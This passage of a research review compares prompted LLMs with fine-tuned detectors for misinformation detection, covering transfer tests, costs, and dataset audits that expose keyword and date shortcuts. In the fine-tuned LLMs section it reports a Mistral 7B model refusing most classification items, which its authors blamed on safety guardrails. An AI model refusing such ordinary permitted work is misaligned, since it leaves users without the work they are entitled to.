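| Method | English headlines | Spanish articles | Portuguese articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 0.945 | 0.801 | 0.975 |
| ModernBERT-large, fine-tuned | 0.846 | 0.863 | 0.941 |
| Best prompt without examples | 0.623 | 0.469 | 0.335 |
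| Best prompt with examples | 0.570 | 0.679 | 0.364 |

Llama averages 0.907 over the three datasets, and ModernBERT-large, a recent encoder, averages 0.883 (the published average is 0.815, which does not match its three scores). Both models score far higher than every prompted model.

The prompted models' scores are so low that something other than the models' ability must have affected them. Half of the Spanish test articles are fake, so guessing would be about 50% accurate. Mistral Nemo, with the short instruction, got 14.5%. A model could only be wrong that consistently if it were detecting a real difference between the fake and genuine articles. Reversing all its verdicts would give 85.5%, almost the same as the best fine-tuned model's 86.3%. A mix-up of the two labels during scoring would produce this pattern, although the researchers do not report one.

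With the short instruction, Qwen must have given many answers on the same articles without a readable label, which the researchers counted as errors. Its accuracy was 33.5% but its F1 was 0.469, and when a test has two equally common labels, the average F1 can be higher than the accuracy only if some answers contain neither label. Adding between one and nine randomly chosen examples raised its accuracy to between 64% and 68%, perhaps because they showed it the expected format. With ten, its accuracy fell to 24%. With examples that an algorithm had picked for variety, its accuracy was 21% to 24%.

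Maggini and colleagues attribute the poor fake-news results mainly to the small models' inability to use their knowledge of the world. But that would push accuracy towards 50%, not 15%, so the Spanish and Portuguese results cannot show how far prompting lags behind fine-tuning. The English result is more plausible, but the best prompted model in English was only 68% accurate, while always answering "true" would have been 74% accurate.

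The comparison on hyperpartisan articles is more believable because the prompted models did reasonably well on them. Qwen reached an F1 of 0.810 with the codebook and 0.780 with the short instruction. Fine-tuned RoBERTa-large reached 0.865, a lead of 5.5 points over Qwen's better score, compared with leads of 18 to 61 points in the fake-news table. Detecting hyperpartisan articles is a different task, so the gap for fake news may be larger.

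### Fine-tuned LLMs

Training an LLM on the task removes the biggest inequality between the two sides. Most researchers do this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which changes only a small part of the model. An LLM consists mostly of large matrices of numbers. LoRA leaves each chosen matrix *W* as it is and learns a correction, which is the product of two thin matrices:

*W′* = *W* + (α ÷ *r*) × *B* × *A*

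*B* has *r* columns, *A* has *r* rows, and α is a fixed scaling factor. Maggini and colleagues used *r* = 8 and α = 16. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, this means training 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million.

In *MegaFake*, Wang, Ng and colleagues (2024) compared LLMs trained this way with fine-tuned encoders. They used two LLMs, GLM and Llama, to rewrite, blend and invent articles based on an existing fake-news collection, and combined the results with articles written by people. They fine-tuned three LLMs on 32,000 texts and tested them on 8,000. On the set with GLM's articles, Llama 3.1 8B reached an accuracy of 91.6% and DeBERTa 90.9%. On the set with Llama's articles, they reached 95.8% and 94.9%. With this many test texts, differences of under one point are probably real, but they hardly matter in practice.

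Training made a much larger difference than the type of model. Without fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B scored 55.6% and 58.8% on the two sets, 36 to 37 points lower than with it. GPT-4o, with a one-line prompt and no training, scored 42% on both.

The labels explain some of this. Wang and colleagues labelled a true article fake if an LLM had rewritten it in a sensational tone without changing its content, but legitimate if an LLM had polished it to sound more professional. The labels therefore partly reflect how a text was made, which fine-tuned models can learn to recognise. A model that is only asked "legitimate or fake?" is not told the labelling rule, so GPT-4o's 42% is a poor measure of its ability to spot false news.

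Refusals had a large effect in this study, unlike in the Reddit one. Mistral 7B scored 1.4% and 2.4%, and Wang and colleagues report that its safety guardrails made it refuse most of the time. The instruction-tuned version scored 61% and 64% on the same question. The plain version has had no training in following instructions, which may explain the missing answers better than safety guardrails do. Either way, its score reflects a failure to answer rather than a judgement about the news. Failing to answer also differs from deliberately answering "not enough evidence", which can be correct.

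Results are mixed in studies that train both LLMs and encoders. Raza and colleagues found that RoBERTa scored 9 points higher than a fine-tuned Mistral 7B. In the newer tests, Llama 3.1 8B scores slightly higher than the encoders on average, but lower than ModernBERT-large on the Spanish articles. Small LLMs may have improved enough to catch up, but the datasets differ too much to be sure of this.

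### More steps per verdict

Researchers can also give an LLM labelled data without changing its parameters. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *RoE-FND*, built a system that keeps notes on its past mistakes. It first works through a labelled training set:

1. The LLM analyses a news item and gives a verdict.
2. It analyses the item again, this time knowing the correct label.
3. Where the first verdict was wrong and the second right, the LLM compares the two analyses, writes down what went wrong, and stores the note.

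For a new item, the LLM gives a verdict with an analysis, then writes a second analysis that argues for the opposite verdict. It then retrieves the note on the most similar past item, turns that note into advice, and uses the advice to decide which analysis is better.

Yang and colleagues gave this system and its rivals the evidence that came with each dataset. The table shows accuracy with GPT-4o mini as the LLM.

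| Dataset | GPT-4o mini, asked directly (%) | GPT-4o mini with RoE-FND (%) | Best trained system (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHEF (Chinese) | 74.0 | 89.1 | 78.9 |
| Snopes | 74.5 | 86.0 | 84.1 |
| PolitiFact | 57.5 | 71.2 | 72.9 |

When asked directly, GPT-4o mini performs worse than the best trained system on all three datasets. With the extra steps, it performs clearly better on CHEF. On the other two datasets, the results are too close to show which is better, because the test sets have only 868 and 650 items. A researcher who had tried only the direct question would have concluded that trained systems are better.

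Yang and colleagues call their method training-free because the model's parameters do not change. But it isn't zero-shot, because the notes come from between 1,900 and 5,800 labelled items, the same data that the trained systems learned from. Sharing this data makes the comparison more even than most. The gain combines the effects of the notes and of arguing both sides, so the scores in the table don't show how much the labelled data contributed.

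### Unequal tuning

Dell'Oglio and colleagues describe the tuning budget in their ten-dataset comparison as uniform. They chose the best of three prompts for each LLM and ran a grid search, which tries combinations of settings such as the learning rate, for each trained model. The number of tuning rounds was equal, but they also fitted DeBERTa's parameters to the training texts, typically 60% of each dataset.

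Adding examples to the prompt made little difference overall. It raised Qwen3-32B's F1 from 0.75 to 0.81 on Isot, the general news dataset, and lowered it from 0.81 to 0.76 on celebrity news. The average gain was 0.014. Choosing the better version for each dataset after seeing the scores only reduces DeBERTa's average lead from 0.086 to 0.076. Better prompts than these three may exist, but the choice between examples and no examples does not explain the gap.

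Having to answer without its usual reasoning may have been a more serious handicap for Qwen3-32B. The evidence on whether reasoning helps is mixed. In the study by Hu and colleagues, step-by-step prompts improved GPT-3.5's zero-shot score on English entertainment news but lowered its few-shot score on Chinese news. Maggini and colleagues found that such prompts usually did worse than a codebook, although Mistral Nemo got its best score on English headlines with them. Unlike Qwen3, these models had not been trained specifically to reason at length before answering, so the results may not apply to it. Qwen3-32B might well have scored higher with its reasoning on, but how much higher is unknown.

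### Cost per item

Trained detectors are much faster and cheaper to run. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, RoBERTa took 0.007 seconds per comment on the researchers' own hardware, with no fee. The commercial LLMs took 9 to 12 seconds, including the time to send the request over the network. The researchers put the price per 1,000 comments at $3.11 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, $1.32 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and $0.18 for Gemini Flash Lite 2.5.

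These prices overstate the cost of a single pass because they include both sets of labels and repeated calls. Dividing the total bill by the number of calls gives about $1.45, $0.41 and $0.05 per 1,000 calls. At those rates, a million comments would cost roughly $1,450 with Sonnet and $50 with Gemini. More elaborate methods multiply the cost. RoE-FND, for example, needs at least four LLM steps per item, and its analyses are much longer than a one-word label.

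The running costs exclude the labels that a trained detector needs. If we assume that a label costs 50 cents, labelling the 720 comments available for training RoBERTa in each round would cost $360, enough for almost 250,000 calls to Sonnet. The LLM is therefore cheaper for a small job despite its higher price per item, but for millions of similar posts, the trained detector's lower running costs soon make up for the cost of labelling.

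### The age of the models

None of these studies tested the strongest public LLMs as of December 2026, which are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both released in November, and Google's Gemini 4.

| Study | Newest LLMs prompted | Released | Age in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pelrine and colleagues | GPT-4 | March 2023 | almost 4 years |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B | mid-2024 | about 2½ years |
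| Maggini and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | September 2024 | just over 2 years |
| Yang and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 2 years |
| Dell’Oglio and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | April 2025 | over 1½ years |
| Lee and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | under 1 year |

Some of the LLMs were also small for their time. Since LLMs have improved quickly, the published scores probably underestimate how well a current LLM would do with the same prompts. The encoders have changed less, with RoBERTa dating from 2019 and DeBERTa from 2020, so the comparisons are probably biased in favour of trained detectors.

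This does not prove that a current LLM would win, because more capable models have not reliably done better on these tasks. In the Reddit study, macro-F1 was 0.42 for the Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 0.47 for the one with 70 billion, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Sonnet did worse than Haiku until the labels changed. Yang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters was only slightly better than the 7-billion version when both used their method.

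A stronger LLM would still have to guess a dataset's labeling conventions, such as that Wang and colleagues count a true story in a sensational tone as fake, or that a joke about bleach counts as belief. Newer models' training data may also include more of the test answers.

Fine-tuned LLMs could improve too. Those in the studies by Maggini and colleagues and Wang and colleagues have only 6 to 12 billion parameters and are more than two years old. If newer LLMs do better when prompted, they may also do better when fine-tuned, and the advantage of training over prompting could remain.

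## Tests on data the detectors were not trained on

A detector in use has to classify stories that appeared after its training ended. For example, a detector trained on political articles from 2016 would have had no labelled examples about COVID-19 when the first rumours about it spread. Transfer tests, in which researchers train a detector on one dataset and test it on another, are closer to real use than tests in which the training and test texts share their sources, period and labelling rules.

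Datasets usually differ in topic, text length, date and labelling rules all at once. Dell'Oglio and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments cannot separate the effects of these differences. Transfer tests can also be harder than real use, since an organisation that runs a detector can keep adding labelled examples as new stories appear.

### One training set, nine test sets

Dell'Oglio and colleagues trained each detector on one of their ten datasets and tested it on the other nine, which gives 90 scores per detector. They also trained on nine datasets and tested on the tenth. The LLMs received only a prompt, which in the few-shot version included a few examples from the training data. The table shows median F1 scores. Guessing on a balanced test with two labels gives about 0.50.

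| System | Trained and tested on the same dataset | Trained on one other dataset | Trained on nine other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts with logistic regression | 0.765 | 0.520 | – |
| BERT | 0.805 | 0.510 | – |
| DeBERTa | 0.865 | 0.535 | 0.600 |
| MERMAID (built for unseen topics) | – | – | 0.645 |
| Zephyr-7B, zero-shot | 0.645 | 0.615 | 0.615 |
| Llama3-8B, zero-shot | 0.740 | 0.745 | 0.730 |
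| Qwen3-32B, zero-shot | 0.770 | 0.770 | 0.770 |
| Qwen3-32B, few-shot | 0.755 | 0.760 | 0.775 |

(The paper prints identical scores for BERT and logistic regression in the nine-dataset experiment, presumably a copying error, so the table omits them.)

DeBERTa does little better than guessing on datasets it was not trained on. It trails zero-shot Qwen by 0.235, after leading by about 0.10 in the same-dataset tests. That earlier difference was not significant under the Nemenyi test. Here, the same test shows a significant difference between the LLMs and all the trained detectors, but not among the trained detectors themselves.

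DeBERTa's average score on the other datasets ranges from 0.43 to 0.68, depending on the training set. It scored 0.68 on general-topic datasets after training on only 500 articles of celebrity news. After training on Isot's 44,000 articles, it scored 1.00 on Isot itself but 0.47 on general-topic datasets. The "Reuters" openings in Isot are little help in judging other kinds of text, such as tweets about vaccines.

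Few-shot Qwen mostly scores between 0.52 and 0.87. The paper lists these scores by training dataset, but they closely match Qwen's results on the same-named datasets in the other experiments. The range therefore seems to reflect how hard each dataset is for Qwen rather than how much the source of the examples matters. Examples from other datasets gave no clear benefit, leaving Qwen's median almost unchanged and lowering Llama's from 0.745 to 0.705.

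### Topic and genre

Dell'Oglio and colleagues grouped the datasets by topic and by genre to find out which kind of change between training and test data makes detectors perform worse. Six datasets cover general topics and four cover narrow ones: Islamic issues, the war in Syria, COVID-19 and the Notre-Dame fire. In the genre grouping, six consist of full articles and four contain posts or short statements. They conclude that detectors do best when the training and test data are of the same kind, and that a change of genre is a major barrier.

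DeBERTa's scores support this only weakly. Averaged over the training sets, they are:

| DeBERTa trained on | Tested on the same kind | Tested on the other kind |
|---|---|---|
| General topics | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Narrow topics | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Articles | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Posts and short statements | 0.52 | 0.55 |

Training and testing on the same kind of data helps in two rows and slightly hurts in the other two. The researchers also report that training on articles transfers better to short texts than the reverse, but DeBERTa's averages show the opposite. All these differences are small next to the 0.33 drop in DeBERTa's median when it is tested on a dataset it was not trained on. Apparently, it does poorly even when the new dataset covers a similar topic in the same format.

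### Cues that fail elsewhere

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over Tricks*, tested one explanation for such failures, that detectors learn shortcuts. They selected training texts in which, for example, the false items were mostly negative in tone and the true ones mostly positive, then reversed the pairing in the test. On PHEME, the Twitter rumour dataset, DeBERTa's accuracy was 31.0%, compared with 89.7% after training on a random selection of the same size. An accuracy far below 50% means the detector was largely sorting the texts by tone. The effect varied a lot between datasets, and on PolitiFact articles the same reversal lowered accuracy by only 5 points.

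The researchers also had Llama 3 rewrite texts from 16 datasets, for instance in a formal or an informal tone. The tone paired with one label in the training data was paired with the opposite label in the test data. DeBERTa's average accuracy fell from 80.2% to 6.7%, while that of Llama 3, prompted to act as a detector, fell from 58.8% to 56.4%.

This result shows how badly a trained detector can fail when it relies on a shortcut, but not how often that happens, because the researchers deliberately built a worst case. They also kept DeBERTa's parameters fixed and trained only a small classifier on top, which is weaker than full fine-tuning. The LLM's steady performance is less impressive than it looks, because it was not much better than guessing to begin with.

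### Detectors built for unseen topics

DeBERTa was not designed to cope with new topics, so its failure doesn't show what trained systems can do at their best. MERMAID, which Liguori, Pisani and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking domain barriers*, built for this purpose, combines several detectors:

1. It trains a separate detector on each known dataset. Each one adds three small trainable layers to a DeBERTa whose own parameters stay fixed.
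2. It trains each detector further on 300 labelled examples from each of the other known datasets.
3. For each dataset, it merges all the detectors trained on or adapted to that dataset into one "expert".
4. It trains a gate, a small network that reads the text and decides how much weight each expert gets.

If expert *i* gives the text a probability *p*ᵢ of being fake and the gate assigns it the weight *z*ᵢ, the result is

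P(fake) = Σ *z*ᵢ × *p*ᵢ

A text about an unfamiliar disease might then go mainly to the experts on health and science news. To help with this, the gate also learns to recognise which dataset each training text came from.

Liguori and colleagues tested MERMAID on five datasets, holding each out of training in turn. Its macro-F1 ranged from 0.52 on GossipCop and LIAR to 0.65 on news about the 2016 US election. It beat four earlier detectors on every dataset, by margins from less than 0.01 to 0.16, but its scores were still low. Removing any one of four training components lowered the score on PolitiFact from 0.58 to between 0.34 and 0.38, well below what guessing would score. Liguori and colleagues did not test an LLM.

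Dell'Oglio and colleagues did, in the experiment with nine training datasets. The F1 scores below are ordered by MERMAID's result on the held-out dataset.

| Held-out dataset | DeBERTa | MERMAID | Qwen3-32B, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horne (political news) | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Politifact (political articles) | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Isot (general news) | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Celebrity | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
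| NDF (Notre-Dame fire) | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| FakeVsSatire | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Fakes (war in Syria) | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Infodemic (COVID-19) | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Cidii (Islamic issues) | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| LIAR-PLUS (political statements) | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.58 |

MERMAID beats Qwen on four datasets. Its three best results are on news collections that are mostly about politics and cover overlapping periods, so the other nine datasets probably contained similar articles. On the COVID-19 and Islamic issues datasets, which did not closely resemble any of the training sets, MERMAID scored slightly below chance, while Qwen scored 0.83 and 0.92. Qwen leads MERMAID by 0.10 on average, but the results vary so much between datasets that the standard error is 0.06. Qwen's average lead over DeBERTa is more certain, at 0.14 with a similar standard error.

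MERMAID's scores also shifted a lot after a small change in the data. When the researchers removed the two datasets that label satire as real, about 1% of all the texts, its score fell by 0.15 on celebrity news and rose by 0.13 on Islamic issues. Either a few hundred texts strongly affect its scores or its results vary considerably between training runs.

Adding information about each story helps more than improving how a detector reads its text. *Cross-Domain Fake News Detection on Unseen Domains* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents DAUD, a detector that also uses information about the people who shared or commented on a story. An LLM summarises each article's style, logic and sourcing. It also writes a profile of each user, predicts which stories that user would share, and revises the profile until the predictions match the user's actual history. A network then combines these descriptions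 with the original data and is trained to keep only the patterns that hold across topics.

The researchers trained DAUD on two topics and tested it on a third:

| Unseen topic | Best earlier detector (F1, %) | DAUD (F1, %) | DAUD with training data on the topic (F1, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 75.9 | 78.0 | 96.5 |
| Entertainment | 71.7 | 73.3 | 89.1 |
| COVID-19 | 70.6 | 73.0 | 92.3 |

These scores are well above guessing, so trained detectors can transfer to a new topic. The best earlier detectors in this comparison also use information about users. But DAUD still loses 16 to 19 points without labelled data on the new topic. It also relies on users who have shared stories on both the old and new topics, which it cannot do for a story that nobody has shared yet.

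GPT-4o mini scored 63.8%, 43.1% and 61.7% on the three topics, much lower than DAUD. However, it is a small model from 2024, and DAUD gets some of its features from an LLM. The result is therefore better evidence for combining an LLM with training and user data than for going back to older detectors.

Other hybrids rely on the LLM more heavily. In *Weakly Supervised Veracity Classification with LLM-Predicted Credibility Signals*, Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2023) had an LLM look for 19 signs that journalists and fact-checkers use to judge credibility, then combined the answers without any human verdicts on the articles. They report that this beat the best supervised model by 63% when the training and test data came from different domains. *A Multi-Agent Framework with Automated Decision Rule Optimization for Cross-Domain Misinformation Detection* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025)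 does use labelled data, but to improve written decision rules. Several LLM agents analyse the news, and the system revises its rules by testing them on practice tasks that involve a change of domain.

Researchers can also fit a detector to an LLM's activations, the internal numbers it computes while reading a text. *Latent Fact-Checking* (2026) looks for a direction in these numbers that separates false statements from true ones. A direction found on LIAR or on FACTORS, another set of statements, lost only 5–10% of its accuracy on the other. Directions found on AVeriTeC transferred less reliably, perhaps because its claims depend on retrieved evidence. These losses are relative, and even a small one can matter when accuracy starts low. For example, a detector with 65% accuracy would fall to 58.5% if it lost a tenth of that accuracy.

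Poor transfer also affects detectors for posts with images. *XFacta* (2025) reports that specialist detectors trained on one older dataset generalise badly to recent posts from X. But a detector trained on XFacta's own posts reached 89.2% accuracy on items from the fact-checking site Snopes, so transfer evidently depends heavily on the training data and how similar the new material is to it.

### What an LLM's steady score means

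Qwen's median is 0.77 in all three columns of the first table, but this does not prove that it generalises. A zero-shot LLM gets the same kind of prompt and largely the same texts in every experiment, so little could change its score. The transfer test removes the trained detectors' advantage without giving the LLM anything new.

Dell'Oglio and colleagues themselves raise a more serious objection, which is that the LLMs' pre-training data may have included similar content. The datasets cover events from 2007 to 2021 and are publicly available, while Qwen3 dates from 2025. Its training data could include the articles, later reports that settled the facts, or even the labels. A dataset that was not used to train DeBERTa may therefore still overlap with Qwen3's training data.

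The researchers think the effect is probably limited, because examples from other datasets sometimes lowered the LLMs' scores. This is weak evidence, since misleading examples could also lower the scores of a model whose training data included some of the answers, and Qwen's few-shot median did not fall at all. Information about past events helps when an old rumour returns, but does not help much with a new one. A better test uses claims that appeared after the model's knowledge cut-off.

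### GPT-4 on other languages and later claims

Pelrine and colleagues ran such a test, and also tested transfer to CT-FAN-22, the collection of varied news articles. They trained RoBERTa-large on LIAR's short statements and gave GPT-4 no examples. On the English articles, RoBERTa's accuracy was 47.5% and GPT-4's was 67.8%. The best earlier system, which had trained on articles from the same collection, reached 54.7%. The German part had no training data, and there GPT-4 reached 57.6%, compared with 42.7% for the best earlier system, even though GPT-4's prompt was in English.

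GPT-4's lead is far too large to be sampling error, but the test doesn't show how much of RoBERTa's poor performance came from being trained on different data. Yu and colleagues found that RoBERTa also did badly on CT-FAN-22 after training on it directly.

To test models on later claims, Pelrine and colleagues collected LIAR-New, 1,957 statements that PolitiFact checked between the end of September 2021 and November 2022. GPT-4's knowledge mostly stops in September 2021, and the researchers left that month's 27 statements out of their tests. Three people marked each statement by whether it contains enough context to judge. "Possible" means that the claim is clear enough, "Hard" that important context is missing, and "Impossible" that nobody could judge the statement as it stands. One of the researchers' examples of an impossible statement is that "the senator" called the earth flat, without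 indicating which senator.

About 85% of the statements are false, so the table shows macro-F1, on which always answering "false" would score only about 46. The version of RoBERTa-large in the table was trained on LIAR's six ratings.

| Statements | Number collected | GPT-4, asked for 0 or 1 | GPT-4, 0–100 score split at 50 | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | 927 | 73.7 | 61.5 | 57.3 |
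| Hard | 581 | 68.8 | 61.1 | 60.9 |
| Impossible | 449 | 58.5 | 49.9 | 71.5 |
| All | 1,957 | 68.8 | 60.5 | 64.0 |

GPT-4 performs worse as the statements provide less context, while RoBERTa performs better. Different proportions of true statements in the three groups could explain part of each trend, but both systems judged the same statements within each group. With the 0-or-1 prompt, GPT-4 scores 16 points higher than RoBERTa on the possible statements and 13 points lower on the impossible ones.

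Facts cannot settle an impossible statement, so RoBERTa must be using something else, such as the subjects and phrases common in statements PolitiFact rates false. GPT-4 seems to rely more on what a statement claims and on general knowledge, which is why it does worse when context is missing. Pelrine and colleagues expect RoBERTa's cues not to generalise. The cues it learned from LIAR's 2007–2016 statements still worked on statements from 2021–2022, but both sets come from PolitiFact. The cues were of little use on the more varied CT-FAN-22.

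LIAR-New is better evidence of generalisation than the cross-dataset tests, because GPT-4's training data is unlikely to have included most of the verdicts, though it may have included the older facts behind many of the claims. GPT-4's overall lead over RoBERTa depends on the prompt. When GPT-4 rates statements from 0 to 100, it scores 60.5 to RoBERTa's 64.0. Results with the winning prompt, which asks for a 0 or 1, also vary between versions of GPT-4. On the original LIAR, accuracy with that prompt fell from 66.5% to 56.0% in a later version.

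### Genre effects in newer LLMs

Some newer LLMs are also more likely to label genuine entertainment news as fake than genuine hard news. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* tested four LLMs on 1,421 entertainment stories and 379 hard-news reports from GossipCop, all genuine. GPT-5.2 labelled 20.9% of the entertainment stories and 12.1% of the hard-news reports as fake. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the figures were 17.5% and 7.4%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash made few such errors and showed no comparable gap. This result alone does not show that they are better at telling fake news from genuine news, because a model that never answered "fake" would make no such errors.

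Writing style does not seem to explain the gap. When 50 of the entertainment stories were rewritten as hard news, GPT-5.2 labeled 32% of them fake, up from 22%. Telling the models that they were fact-checkers of entertainment news corrected about half of DeepSeek's false alarms but hardly any of GPT-5.2's. DeepSeek also detected only 51% of the fake entertainment stories with the neutral prompt. An LLM that needs no training data may still need separate testing, and perhaps a different prompt, for each kind of news.

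## Audits of the datasets

Trained detectors often fail transfer tests, which use unfamiliar data. To find out what the detectors had learned instead of how to recognize misinformation, several researchers have examined the datasets. The largest audit is by Thibault and colleagues, who presented it at the KDD data-mining conference in 2025. They collected 75 datasets and examined 45 in depth, 36 with claims of one or two sentences and 9 with longer texts. They checked whether a few words or the date could predict the label, and whether the texts contain enough information for anyone to judge their accuracy.

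### Labels that depend on a few words

For the keyword check, Thibault and colleagues trained a random forest on the 40 most frequent words in each dataset, excluding stop words such as "the". A random forest combines many decision trees, each of which assigns a label through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the text contains "Trump". The forest uses only those 40 words and ignores their order. If its macro-F1 is far above the roughly 50 expected from guessing, a few words predict the label, and a stronger detector such as RoBERTa can learn the same pattern.

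Twelve datasets failed, including TruthSeeker2023, where the forest scored 66.8. Its makers started from about 1,400 claims that PolitiFact had rated, searched for tweets using keywords from each claim, and labelled each tweet according to the claim it matched. They collected about 180,000 tweets, or nearly 130 per claim, so one false claim about a politician can result in many tweets that name the politician being labelled "false". Of the 10,664 tweets that contain "Biden", all but 44 are labelled "false", as are all 2,584 that contain "Harris". By contrast, 63% of the tweets that contain "Trump" are labelled "true". A detector trained on these tweets might reject the statement that Joe Biden won the 2020 election simply because it contains his name.

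The forest scored even higher, 82.2, on IFND, a collection of Indian news. The true items come from news outlets and the false ones largely from fact-checking columns. The word "fact" appears in 9,384 items, and all but 17 of them are false, presumably because the columns' headlines often contain "fact check". GPT-4 without web search scored 42.0 on IFND, 40 points lower than a trained detector could score with a vocabulary of 40 words.

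LIAR and FEVER passed. The forest scored 39.5 and 41.3 on them, almost exactly what it would score by always answering "true", so it found nothing useful in the frequent words. The datasets could still contain other clues to which claims are false. Most lists of stop words include "not", for example, so if a dataset's writers often made false claims by negating true ones, this check would probably miss that pattern.

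### Dates and tweet IDs

In *The Surprising Performance of Simple Baselines for Misinformation Detection*, Pelrine, Danovitch and Rabbany (2021) came across the date problem while comparing general language models with detectors designed specially for misinformation. The general models, such as BERT and RoBERTa, were fine-tuned without any adjustment of the settings, and they often matched the specialised detectors. On the true and false tweets in Twitter16, a widely used rumour dataset, RoBERTa's macro-F1 was 95.7, compared with 75.9 for the best published system.

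But Twitter16 and its sister dataset Twitter15 were easy to classify without reading the tweets. Twitter derives each tweet's ID from the time of posting. For tweets of that period, the first two digits narrow the time to about four weeks and the first three to about three days. The researchers trained a random forest on these digits alone. Twitter15 has four equally common labels (true, false, unverified and non-rumour), so guessing would score 25. The forest scored 72.1 with two digits and 80.1 with three, while the best published system, which did read the tweets, scored 91.0. With two digits, the forest identified the non-rumours almost perfectly.

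Thibault and colleagues repeated this test with two labels and extended it to other datasets, using the date itself where there was no tweet ID. They also ran GPT-4 on many of the same datasets.

| Dataset | Date only (F1) | GPT-4 without search (F1) | GPT-4 with search (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter16 | 95.9 | 55.8 | 49.2 |
| Twitter15 | 85.6 | 66.5 | 57.7 |
| Rumors (from Snopes) | 74.2 | 80.7 | 69.5 |
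| X-Fact (25 languages) | 61.5 | 53.0 | 55.0 |
| LIAR-New | 53.7 | 63.6 | 69.7 |

Predicting labels from the date works better than GPT-4 on three of these five datasets. Merging labels seems to explain part of the result on Twitter15 and Twitter16. Judging from the label counts, the audit treats non-rumours as true, and on Twitter15 these are the easiest tweets to identify by date. The date hardly helps predict labels on LIAR-New, the set of later PolitiFact claims. Only 19 of the 45 datasets include dates or tweet IDs, so nobody can run this check on the other 26.

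### Why a high score on Twitter16 may have nothing to do with truth

On the two-label version of Twitter16, a program that uses three digits and no text outscores GPT-4 by 40 points. A fine-tuned detector that scored 85 would lead GPT-4 by 29 points, but its score would be no evidence that it can tell a true tweet from a false one, since the program scores higher without using any text.

Text detectors don't take the tweet ID as input, but the words reveal much of the same information. In Twitter15, all 44 tweets that contain "Trump" are labelled either "unverified" or "non-rumour". In Twitter16, a tweet that contains "Steve" is almost certain to be labelled "false", because the dataset includes a dozen exact copies of one false tweet about Steve Jobs and five near-copies. A random split puts most of the copies in the training data and the rest in the test data.

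*Probing Spurious Correlations in Popular Event-Based Rumor Detection Benchmarks* (Wu and Hooi, 2022) explains how spurious correlations arose in Twitter15 and Twitter16. The datasets' makers chose news events, searched for tweets by keyword, and gave every tweet about an event the same label. Twitter15 contains 80 tweets about the death of the actor Paul Walker, all labelled "true", and 78 of them include his name. A detector trained on some of these tweets can label the others correctly by recognising his name, without assessing whether the claim is true.

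To measure the effect, Wu and Hooi retrained eight detectors, including BERT, RoBERTa and the graph network Bi-GCN, on data split so that no event appears in both the training and test sets. With four labels, random guessing would be right about 25% of the time.

| Dataset | Accuracy with shared events (%) | Accuracy on unseen events (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter15 | 74.0–89.2 | 30.5–42.8 |
| Twitter16 | 72.7–90.2 | 28.8–44.3 |
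| PHEME | 58.3–69.2 | 37.3–43.4 |

On unseen events, the detectors lose most of their advantage over guessing. Bi-GCN did best in all three datasets but scored only 43% to 44%. This network clearly beat LLMs on rumour threads in the tests by Chen, Wei and colleagues. If those tests had events in common between the training and test data, as is common, much of that lead might not hold for new rumours.

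In a similar case from the 2021 study by Pelrine and colleagues, changing how the data were split reversed the ranking of two systems. On the five largest events in PHEME, with a random split and three labels, RoBERTa scored 87.7 and an earlier specialised system scored 66.7. When both were trained on four of the events and tested on tweets about the fifth, the Charlie Hebdo attack, RoBERTa scored 29.0 and the earlier system 51.3. The second comparison covers only one event and one training run, so the exact scores mean little.

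Twitter16 keeps some of its flaws even when detectors are trained and tested on different events. Its makers combined tweets from several earlier collections, each with its own typical pattern of sharing. In one collection, for example, all the tweets are true and spread quickly. Wu and Hooi gave a random forest only the number of replies and reposts and the length of time over which they appeared. On unseen events, the random forest scored 55.6%, better than any of the eight detectors.

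GPT-4's low scores on these datasets are not a good measure either, because some labels are wrong. One tweet in Twitter15 links to a genuine Reuters photo connected with the shooting down of flight MH17, but is labelled "false" because a similar claim involved a fabricated image. On this tweet, a detector that has learned the label for that event scores better than an LLM that judges the tweet correctly.

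### Celebrities, news outlets and sharing patterns

The same problem affects news articles. *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* (Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues, 2021) examined FakeNewsNet, which combines articles checked by PolitiFact and GossipCop. Logistic regression on the words in the titles was about 78% accurate, and a BERT model that also used the article text was only 81% accurate. The words most strongly associated with unreliable articles included "Brad", "Pitt" and "Jenner", while "season" and "awards" were associated with reliable ones. The researchers think this reflects what fact-checkers choose to check, since many of the unreliable articles have clickbait titles about celebrities.

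Celebrity names may have helped BERT beat GPT-3.5 in the GossipCop test by Hu, Sheng and colleagues. BERT could learn from thousands of examples which celebrities attract invented stories, whereas GPT-3.5 was given at most four examples. The test split its data by date, which addresses the problem of repeated stories, but the same celebrities still appear in new ones.

Other datasets label whole outlets, so a detector can succeed by recognising the outlet. Zhou and colleagues tested this on NELA, a large news collection labelled this way. With a random split, RoBERTa was 96.9% accurate. They then assigned the labels "reliable" and "unreliable" to outlets at random and trained RoBERTa again. It was still 95.0% accurate, which is only possible by memorising which outlet has which label.

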